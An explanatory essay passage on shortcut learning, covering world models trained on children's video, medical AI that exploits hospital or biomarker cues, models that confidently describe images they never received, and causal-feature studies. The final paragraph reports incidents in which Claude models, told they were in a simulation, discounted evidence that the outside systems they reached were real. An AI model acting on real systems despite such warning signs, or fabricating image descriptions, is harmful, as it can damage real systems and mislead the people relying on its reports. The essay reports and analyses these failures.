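In a video of a striped ball rolling across a rug, a hundred scattered patches of the second frame can't show what the ball and the rug look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. The first frame doesn't show how far the ball will roll, so the information about motion comes from the visible patches of the second. If one of them contains a piece of the stripe, the network can use it to work out the ball's new position and redraw the whole ball there. In a test on 100 videos, revealing 10% of the second frame removed about 90% of the prediction error on patches that stayed hidden.

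This separation lets researchers extract information without further training. They make a small change to the input, compare the network's predictions with and without it, and summarise the difference:

- *Motion:* They put a small mark on a point in the first frame and see where it turns up in the predicted second frame.
- *Depth:* They treat simultaneous views from two cameras, placed like a pair of eyes, as the two frames. The points that shift most between them are nearest.
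- *Objects:* They move one patch of a cup in the second frame. The network's prediction moves the rest of the cup too but leaves the table where it is, which reveals the outline of the cup.
- *Physical effects:* They show where a hand will be in the second frame and let the network predict what happens to the things it touches.

A model trained with 45% of each frame hidden received the same total number of patches but did much worse. When the information about motion is spread over many patches, changing one of them has little effect.

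Aw and colleagues call their procedure approximate causal inference. The word "approximate" matters because the network learns what usually accompanies a movement, which may not be what the movement causes. A cup's shadow moves whenever the cup does, so a network that had learned this perfectly might predict that shifting a patch of the shadow will move the cup. The tests of physical effects can't reveal this mistake, because a hand really does cause the movement in all of them.

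### What it learned from children's video

The training video came from BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras on children's heads. Aw and colleagues used 868 hours from 34 children aged about five months to five years, roughly as much as one child sees in three months of being awake. They call the resulting model BabyZWM:

| Task | BabyZWM's performance |
|---|---|
| Following points from one frame to the next | Competitive with specialised systems on real video, slightly worse on synthetic video |
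| Judging which of two points is farther away | Over 90% correct, but below a specialised system that also uses two views |
| Finding the outlines of objects | Similar to several specialised systems, but below the best one |
| Predicting the effects of a moving hand | Close to 100% in almost every category |

Unlike BabyZWM, the specialised systems in the table had learned from human labels or from simulations with known answers. The last row is less impressive than it looks. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was, so a blurry guess that the object moved in roughly the right direction could pass.

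The researchers also trained a model on 132 hours of recordings from one child aged 9 to 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks. So did versions that went through the recordings once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day.

The most informative comparison is with V-JEPA2, a video model that predicts hidden regions as abstract features instead of pixels. The standard version, trained on much more varied video, also scored close to 100% on the hand tests, but a version trained on BabyView did not. The two versions differed only in their training, so the video must account for the drop. Training on children's video also made V-JEPA2 about 10% worse at predicting the activity of higher visual areas in human and monkey brains, compared with about 2% for the Zero-shot World Model.

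V-JEPA2 comes with no procedure for extracting motion or objects without extra training, so Aw and colleagues devised a simple one. To check how much the procedure matters, they also applied it to BabyZWM. BabyZWM still beat V-JEPA2 on motion and depth, but by a much smaller margin, and it no longer competed with the specialised systems. Some of BabyZWM's success therefore comes from procedures that people designed. The researchers suggest that evolution could have given children something similar.

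The tests had important gaps. None required the model to remember an object after it disappeared from view, which would take more than two frames. None showed whether the model could take account of an object's weight, because a hand pushes light and heavy things in the same way. The model also can't name anything, and its predictions blur when several outcomes are possible. No children took the tests, so the results don't show how closely the model's abilities resemble children's.

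### Starting with blurred, grey pictures

Head cameras record a sharper and more colourful world than a young baby sees. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, imitated how sight develops over the first year. For the first 30% of training, their networks saw images that began blurred and almost grey, then gradually gained detail and colour. The rest of the training was ordinary. Throughout, the networks also learned to respond similarly to neighbouring video frames.

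This might help partly because blur removes fine texture but leaves the outlines of objects. The networks then have to start with shape, at a stage when they could otherwise come to rely on an easier cue. Cai and colleagues report that the staged networks recognised objects and judged depth better than networks with standard training, both on familiar kinds of image and on new ones. The gain appeared whether the training videos showed objects from all sides or came from an infant's head camera.

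However, the distorted test images included blurred ones, so part of the gain in robustness may come from practice with blur. The researchers chose the 30% because it gave the best results. The experiment is good evidence that such a sequence can help a machine, but weaker evidence that babies benefit from blurred sight for the same reason.

### Where toddlers look

A head camera also misses the movements of the eyes. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with the same 24 toys, with equipment that tracked where each person was looking. They cut out the part of each frame around the gaze and trained networks to respond similarly to images close together in time. A final layer, trained with labels, then had to recognise the toys. The toddlers' recordings gave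 these accuracies:

| Where the cut-out was centred | Small area, 14 degrees across | Wide view |
|---|---|---|
| On the toddler's gaze | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Straight ahead | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| On random points | 73.6% | 58.9% |

A small cut-out that followed the toddler's gaze gave accuracy 7.9 points higher than a wide view straight ahead. Narrowing the view, which removes much of the background, added 5.4 points, and following the gaze added the other 2.5. But even the straight-ahead view partly reflects what the toddler chooses to look at, because toddlers turn their heads towards the toys that interest them.

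Networks trained on individual toddlers' recordings also did better on average than those trained on individual adults' recordings. The toddlers looked longer at toys they were holding, and longer looks went with better recognition. Children often turn a toy around while holding it, which gives several views of the same object in quick succession. The training method relies on such sequences, so a different method might benefit less. The toddlers were all more than a year old and had already learned a great deal about seeing, while the networks started untrained.

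### Words are harder

Children's video has so far been much less useful for teaching machines words. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two types of model on 863 hours of BabyView video together with the speech that the cameras recorded. One type learns which sentences and images belong together, and the other learns to write captions. In the test, the models had to match words and sentences with pictures. The questions covered nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using words from each model's own training data. Chance was 50%:

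| Training data | Link between words and images (0 to 1) | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.01 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.02 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.92 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

To measure how closely speech matched what was in view, the researchers used an existing model to score how well each utterance fitted the image at that moment, then did the same for randomly shuffled pairs. In BabyView, the real pairs scored hardly better than the shuffled ones. For example, a parent who says "shall we find your shoes?" is usually not looking at shoes. However, the scoring model was trained on internet captions, so it may miss links that a child would notice.

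Lin and colleagues tested how much this link matters by giving photographs the wrong captions. With a quarter of the captions wrong, the matching model scored 65.9%, and with three quarters wrong it still scored 61.2%. It fell to chance only when they shuffled all the captions. So the model could learn even when most of the pairs were wrong, and noise alone doesn't seem to explain its failure on BabyView unless well over three quarters of the utterances there are misleading. The BabyView utterances are also shorter than the captions, averaging five words rather than ten, and they often concern the past or the future.

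Children do learn words from their experience. Lin and colleagues suggest that future models will need to follow gaze and pointing, connect words with things seen earlier or later, and learn from the effects of actions.

### Does a machine need to act, or to see more?

Emmanuel Dupoux, who also worked on *EgoBabyVLM*, argues with LeCun and Malik in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) that machines need to combine learning from observation (System A) with learning from action (System B). Observation gives the learner a compact description of the world and predictions that make planning easier. Action lets it collect the data it needs and separate causes from correlations. A third component, System M, would control when the learner observes, acts, plans or replays memories, using signals such as prediction error and uncertainty. Engineers now make most of these decisions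 when they design a training programme.

Dupoux and colleagues present this as a blueprint and have not built it. They note that getting the system started would be difficult, because each part depends on the others already working. They propose an outer process, modelled on evolution, that would search for good starting points and a good System M over many simulated lifetimes.

Andrew Lampinen, whose agents learned to experiment from recordings, emphasises the data more. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, he argues that larger and richer experience changes what a system learns, so results from small, simplified settings can mislead. For example, Allan Raventós and Mansheej Paul found that a transformer trained on a small variety of problems behaved as if it had memorised them, but began to solve new ones once the variety passed a certain threshold. Lampinen also warns researchers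 against inventing a toy problem to suit their favourite theory and then showing that the theory solves it.

The experiments with chicks and children do not fully fit either position. In the simulated chamber, the agents that acted did worse than the networks that only watched, though the networks had labels in their final test. Some of Pak and colleagues' agents even combined the two kinds of learning, because they earned rewards when their own predictions failed. Dupoux and colleagues could reply that these agents had no System M, but no result can count for or against System M until somebody specifies how it works.

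The Zero-shot World Model shows that a machine can learn a lot about depth, objects and motion by watching alone. This doesn't settle whether a machine could learn about causes the same way, because almost none of the tests could distinguish a cause from something that merely moves at the same time.

Lampinen's argument explains the agents' failure well. The agents saw one object against one background, with no variation to separate the two. The chicks had no more variation than the agents, yet they succeeded. More varied video added little to the Zero-shot World Model, while changing which patches it saw made a large difference. But a child's two weeks of video already includes many rooms, objects and people, so the model may have had enough variety for these tasks.

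A reader of Lampinen's essay objected that simple experiments on people aren't small settings, because the participants bring a lifetime of rich experience. This seems right for adults, but it applies much less to a chick that has only ever seen one object, so the chick results are hard to explain by rich data alone.

Another of Lampinen's examples could support either position. Felix Hill and colleagues found that agents that learned language by acting in a three-dimensional world generalised perfectly to new combinations of words and did much better than agents that learned from still images. Acting may have helped because the agents chose what to do, or because moving around gave them more views of each object.

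The same question applies to children's video, because a network trained on it sees the results of a child's choices but can't make its own. If a toddler turns over a toy truck to see why a wheel has jammed, the network gets a useful view of the underside. But if the network's predictions are worst for the inside of a drawer that the child never opened, it has no way to open the drawer. The adults who watched another person test the nexiom machine were limited in the same way. Researchers could measure the effect of this limit by letting one agent explore a simulated home and training an identical network on the agent's recordings, so that both learn from the same images but only the agent chooses them.

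## Evidence from medical AI and other systems in real conditions

Researchers who plant a cue in photographs or build a virtual chamber know which cues a learner could have picked up. In a hospital or a national survey, the cues come from the equipment, habits and people already there, so researchers usually have to look for shortcuts afterwards. But they also learn which shortcuts occur when nobody is trying to create them.

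### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana University. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both collections scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on those from Indiana.

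About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Another network could tell from the image alone which of the two an X-ray came from, with over 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the metal letter that radiographers use to mark the patient's left or right side. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital, without looking at their lungs, would give an AUC of 0.86. That ranking can't separate patients within the Indiana data, because they all come from the same place.

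In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a more extreme case in networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. In the training data, X-rays of infected patients came from one source and X-rays of other patients came from another, so the source nearly always indicated the diagnosis. The networks' AUC was almost perfect on similar data but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals.

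A network can score lower at a new hospital without having used a shortcut, for example because the patients there have milder disease or the doctors use the word "pneumonia" differently. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also examined which image features influenced the networks, and found that these included text at the edges and the position of the patient's shoulders.

### Tumour properties that occur together

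A shortcut can also be part of the disease. A *biomarker* is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a mutation in a particular gene, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories detect many biomarkers with molecular tests. Researchers have also trained networks to predict them from microscope images of the tissue. These images are cheaper than the tests and usually already exist.

Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such networks in a 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers and compared leading methods, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026).

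One of their examples is the BRAF gene. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A network trained to detect the mutation can therefore do well by detecting signs of MSI. Suppose that out of 1,000 tumours, 100 have MSI and 60 of these carry the mutation, while only 40 of the other 900 do. A network that detected MSI perfectly but used no other information about BRAF would have an AUC of 0.78 for the mutation. Within either group, though, it would give every tumour the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5.

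The researchers therefore *stratified* the patients, testing the networks separately within groups that shared a value of the suspected cue. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at tumours with MSI, for instance, or only at high-grade breast cancers. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* (2026) adds that they also used permutation tests, which reshuffle the data many times to show how large a difference chance alone would produce. It quotes their warning that a model with a high overall AUC can still lack clinical value if it confuses BRAF with MSI, because the two call for different treatments.

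They also compared the networks with *tumour grade*, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. On some tasks, the networks predicted biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy, while grade alone gave around 75%. So the networks made only about a fifth fewer errors than a doctor would make using the grade already in the patient's file.

Stratifying can also make a network look worse than it is. If a mutation makes tumours more abnormal, grade reflects part of the mutation's real effect, and comparing only high-grade tumours removes that part along with any shortcut. Whether a network should use grade depends on whether grade and the biomarker will be correlated in future patients as they were in the training data.

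A 2026 review of 110 studies, *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, is more optimistic and concludes that networks can extract molecular information from routine tissue images. The two positions are compatible, since a network that detects MSI has extracted real molecular information, though not about BRAF. Dawood and colleagues accept that such networks may be useful for screening and research, but don't think they should replace molecular tests yet.

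### Ranking risky attributes before training

Stratifying requires a trained network and a suspected cue. *G-AUDIT*, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, examines the data before anyone trains a network. Its full name, "Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing", contains the two quantities that matter:

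- *Utility* is how much an attribute, such as the type of camera, reveals about the label.
- *Detectability* is how easily a network can recover that attribute from the image or text.

An attribute is risky if it scores high on both. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics, one of which specialises in cancer. The cancer clinic uses a different camera, and its pictures often include a ruler for tracking tumour growth.

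Suppose a ruler appears in 60% of the pictures of malignant growths and 10% of the pictures of benign ones, and that half the growths are malignant. A ruler then carries about 0.21 bits of information about the diagnosis, out of a possible 1 bit. A network can easily detect a ruler. The patient's insurance company might carry just as much information, but it leaves no trace in the picture, so a network couldn't use it.

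In a real set of medical images, G-AUDIT ranked image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest attributes. Few people would think of these attributes first, although these attributes may well identify the clinic or the camera. In health records that researchers use to study stigmatising language by doctors, G-AUDIT ranked the doctor's specialty as riskier than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

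G-AUDIT's ranking shows only possible shortcuts, but a network that uses one can do serious harm. The Jerusalem Post describes a network that learned to associate doctors' ink marks on the skin with malignancy and produced 40% more false alarms on pictures with such marks. G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, so it would probably have missed the black bars that Delzer and Bender found by accident in their tissue images. It also cannot distinguish spurious attributes from stable ones, and a patient's age might well be stable.

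### Describing images that aren't there

Models that answer questions about images can take a shortcut by relying on the question instead of the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, across 20 fields, without supplying any images. A typical question was what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* (2026) puts the number of models at 12, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

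In a *mirage*, a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. The models did this in more than 60% of cases on average, and most did it 90 to 100% of the time when given the additional instructions common in benchmark tests. Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease. Some of these, such as heart attacks and melanoma, require urgent action. If a hospital's upload failed, a doctor might receive a detailed and alarming report on an image the model never received.

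Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from established benchmarks. The table gives accuracy without and with images for three models, calculated from their published counts where necessary:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
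| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Across six benchmarks and four models, the researchers report that models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. This overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on the microscopy questions, but only 57% of its margin over guessing. The researchers also state that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them, but by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on the microscopy questions without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The models do use images, but a large part of their scores does not depend on them.

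Asadi and colleagues showed how much the text can reveal by training a small language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model that could use the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of a question can reveal part of what the image shows. For example, asking which lung contains the fluid reveals that there is fluid in a lung. The held-out questions shared the patterns of the training questions, so testing on them could not show whether a model was relying on those patterns instead of the images.

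To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark builders often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with this instruction than when the question implied that an image was there, so this check finds too few of these questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model exploits hidden patterns only when it proceeds as if it had an image, though they did not examine its internal activity.

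*B-Clean*, the remedy Asadi and colleagues propose, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Only about a quarter of the questions remained, partly because the filter also removes lucky guesses. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned microscopy questions, which is worse than guessing, because the filter keeps only questions that the model answered incorrectly from the text. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

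### Do causal features work better elsewhere?

A common piece of advice is to give a model only features that cause the outcome, since causes should keep working where rulers and metal letters fail. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), put this to the test on 16 tasks with real data in tables, where each row usually describes a person. The tasks included predicting income, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. For each task, they did the following:

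1. They sorted the features with the help of published research. A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set of *arguably causal* features added those with a plausible influence or an influence in both directions.
2. They held back one or more *domains*, such as a group of people of a different race, for the final test.
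3. They trained many kinds of model on each set of features and chose the settings by accuracy in the training domains.
4. They compared accuracy in the training domains with accuracy in the new ones.

The diabetes task shows how strict the sorting was:

| Set of features | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, having smoked in the past |
| Arguably causal, including the causal ones | 17 | Obesity, diet, exercise |
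| Anti-causal (influenced by diabetes) | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease |
| All | 25 | |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. The models with only causal features also didn't lose less accuracy when they moved to a new domain, except in predicting death in hospital, where they lost less because they always predicted the most common outcome.

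Nastl and Hardt also tested the anti-causal features alone in five tasks. In the training domains, these features did no better than always giving the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks. A feature that is useless alone can help when combined with others, as in the XOR problem.

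Methods designed to find stable relations did not help either. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where they could run. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of six tasks.

The comparison put the causal features at a disadvantage. For death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. But they also tried 500 random selections of features for each task, and a selection clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. In that task, models were more accurate in new domains when they left out the skill that the question tests. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this, since the skill surely affects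 whether a pupil gets the answer right.

### Why using everything might win

The theory behind causal features concerns the worst case. It guarantees that a model built on all the direct causes has the smallest possible maximum error when other circumstances may change without limit. It does not promise the best result when they change a little. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate the difference with the formula

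y = a·x + s·b·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, a and b are fixed weights, and s is 1 in training. (In the formula r contributes to y just as x does, so the example really compares a stable feature with an unstable one.) With s still at 1 in the test, the model that uses everything wins. With s at −1, the model that uses only x wins.

A simple case shows where the advantage changes. Let b be 1, and let r be a single feature with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, independent of x. Apart from noise, the model that uses everything has an average squared error of (1 − s)², and the model that uses only x has an error of s². These are equal at s = ½, so using the unstable feature gives the lower error as long as the feature keeps more than half its strength. Differences between groups of survey respondents may rarely be large enough to weaken it beyond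 that point or reverse it.

Another reason is that no survey records every cause of diabetes, and a non-causal feature can stand in for a missing cause. High blood pressure, for instance, might partly reflect years of eating salty food, which the survey did not cover.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a third reason. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, and not in the outcome that usually follows, then the best prediction rule in one domain is also the best in every other. A model that uses all the features and comes close to this rule in its training domain will also come close to it in the others.

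Machlanski and colleagues object that the features labelled causal were often not stable. In the income task, a person's birthplace and race were labelled causal, but their relation to income changed a lot between domains. Many non-causal features in the three datasets they examined barely changed. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden confounders distorted the relations.

Nastl and Hardt also discuss a simpler possibility, that a real cause can have different effects in different places. Smaller classes, for example, seem to have improved teaching in Tennessee much more than in California. If this is the explanation, better labels alone wouldn't help.

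Nastl and Hardt say explicitly that their results don't contradict the theory. Even the theorem that robust agents must learn causal models assumes agents that cope with interventions on every variable, which is a much harder test than moving to another group of people. But the results on the 16 tasks do undermine the practical advice to keep only the features that experts call causal.

The advice may still be right where somebody will act on the prediction. Nastl and Hardt mention pneumonia deaths as a promising case. In one set of American hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would predict deaths accurately as long as doctors kept treating these patients the same way. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that had kept them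 alive.

### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for the idea that developers should simply aim for the highest accuracy on data like their own. It compared a wide range of models on photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, and found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too. The relation was weaker in some cases, including tissue samples from different hospitals. Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

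Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that average accuracy on unfamiliar examples can hide a large subset on which the models that do better on familiar data do worse. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each one got right. A program then searched for such a subset, and the researchers checked it with models that had not been used in the search.

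On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy at home and accuracy there was 0.86 overall. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images, it was −0.60. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Unfamiliar data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
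| Tissue samples from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The relation can reverse in 77% of the images and still be strongly positive overall. Suppose a better model loses 1 point of accuracy on that 77% and gains 10 points on the remaining 23%. Its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. A correlation shows only how consistently two quantities move together, so the reversal could be consistent across models even if each model loses very little accuracy on those images.

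Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the subsets reflect spurious correlations. In the wildlife photographs, for example, the subset contained partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining photographs showed bobcats in daylight, as the training photographs did. Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. To check this, the researchers looked at the images that models misclassified most often, which are the most likely to be mislabelled or very hard, and found that the correlation for these was close to zero. The chest X-ray subset contained somewhat more patients with certain conditions of the lung's lining (68% compared with 61%), but this is only a modest clue to what went wrong.

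These results also affect how to interpret comparisons of training methods. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether models avoid spurious correlations. If using every available cue improves accuracy in both the training environment and new ones, a method that discards unstable cues has little chance of scoring higher. This may partly explain why no method clearly beat ordinary training on DomainBed.

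More data can also reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, prove for a simple linear model that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make error on unfamiliar data large. They also found that models that do better on familiar data can then do worse on unfamiliar data. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, looked for this effect on eight real tasks, such as predicting flight delays, the weather and cooking times, with up to about ten million training examples. The test data mostly came from a later period than the training data.

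With smaller training sets, accuracy on data from the training period and accuracy on later data mostly rose together. From around a million examples, adding more could improve the first but reduce the second. This happened on several tasks when the researchers chose a neural network's settings by its accuracy on data from the training period. When they chose the settings using a modest amount of data from closer to the test period, kept only for that purpose, accuracy on the later data generally held steady or improved as the training set grew.

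### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

In most of these studies, several things changed at once. A new hospital has different patients, machines and labelling habits, and researchers can't change just one of these, the way they could put the same bird on a different background. Outsiders also often don't know what data commercial models were trained on. Field evidence can show that a system failed, and sometimes which cue it used, but it rarely shows what in training caused the failure.

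*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines incidents in which Claude models discounted evidence that the outside systems they reached were real. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. The models may have relied on a pattern that usually held in training, that such statements are true, but the incidents alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a general tendency to pursue a task regardless of warning signs.
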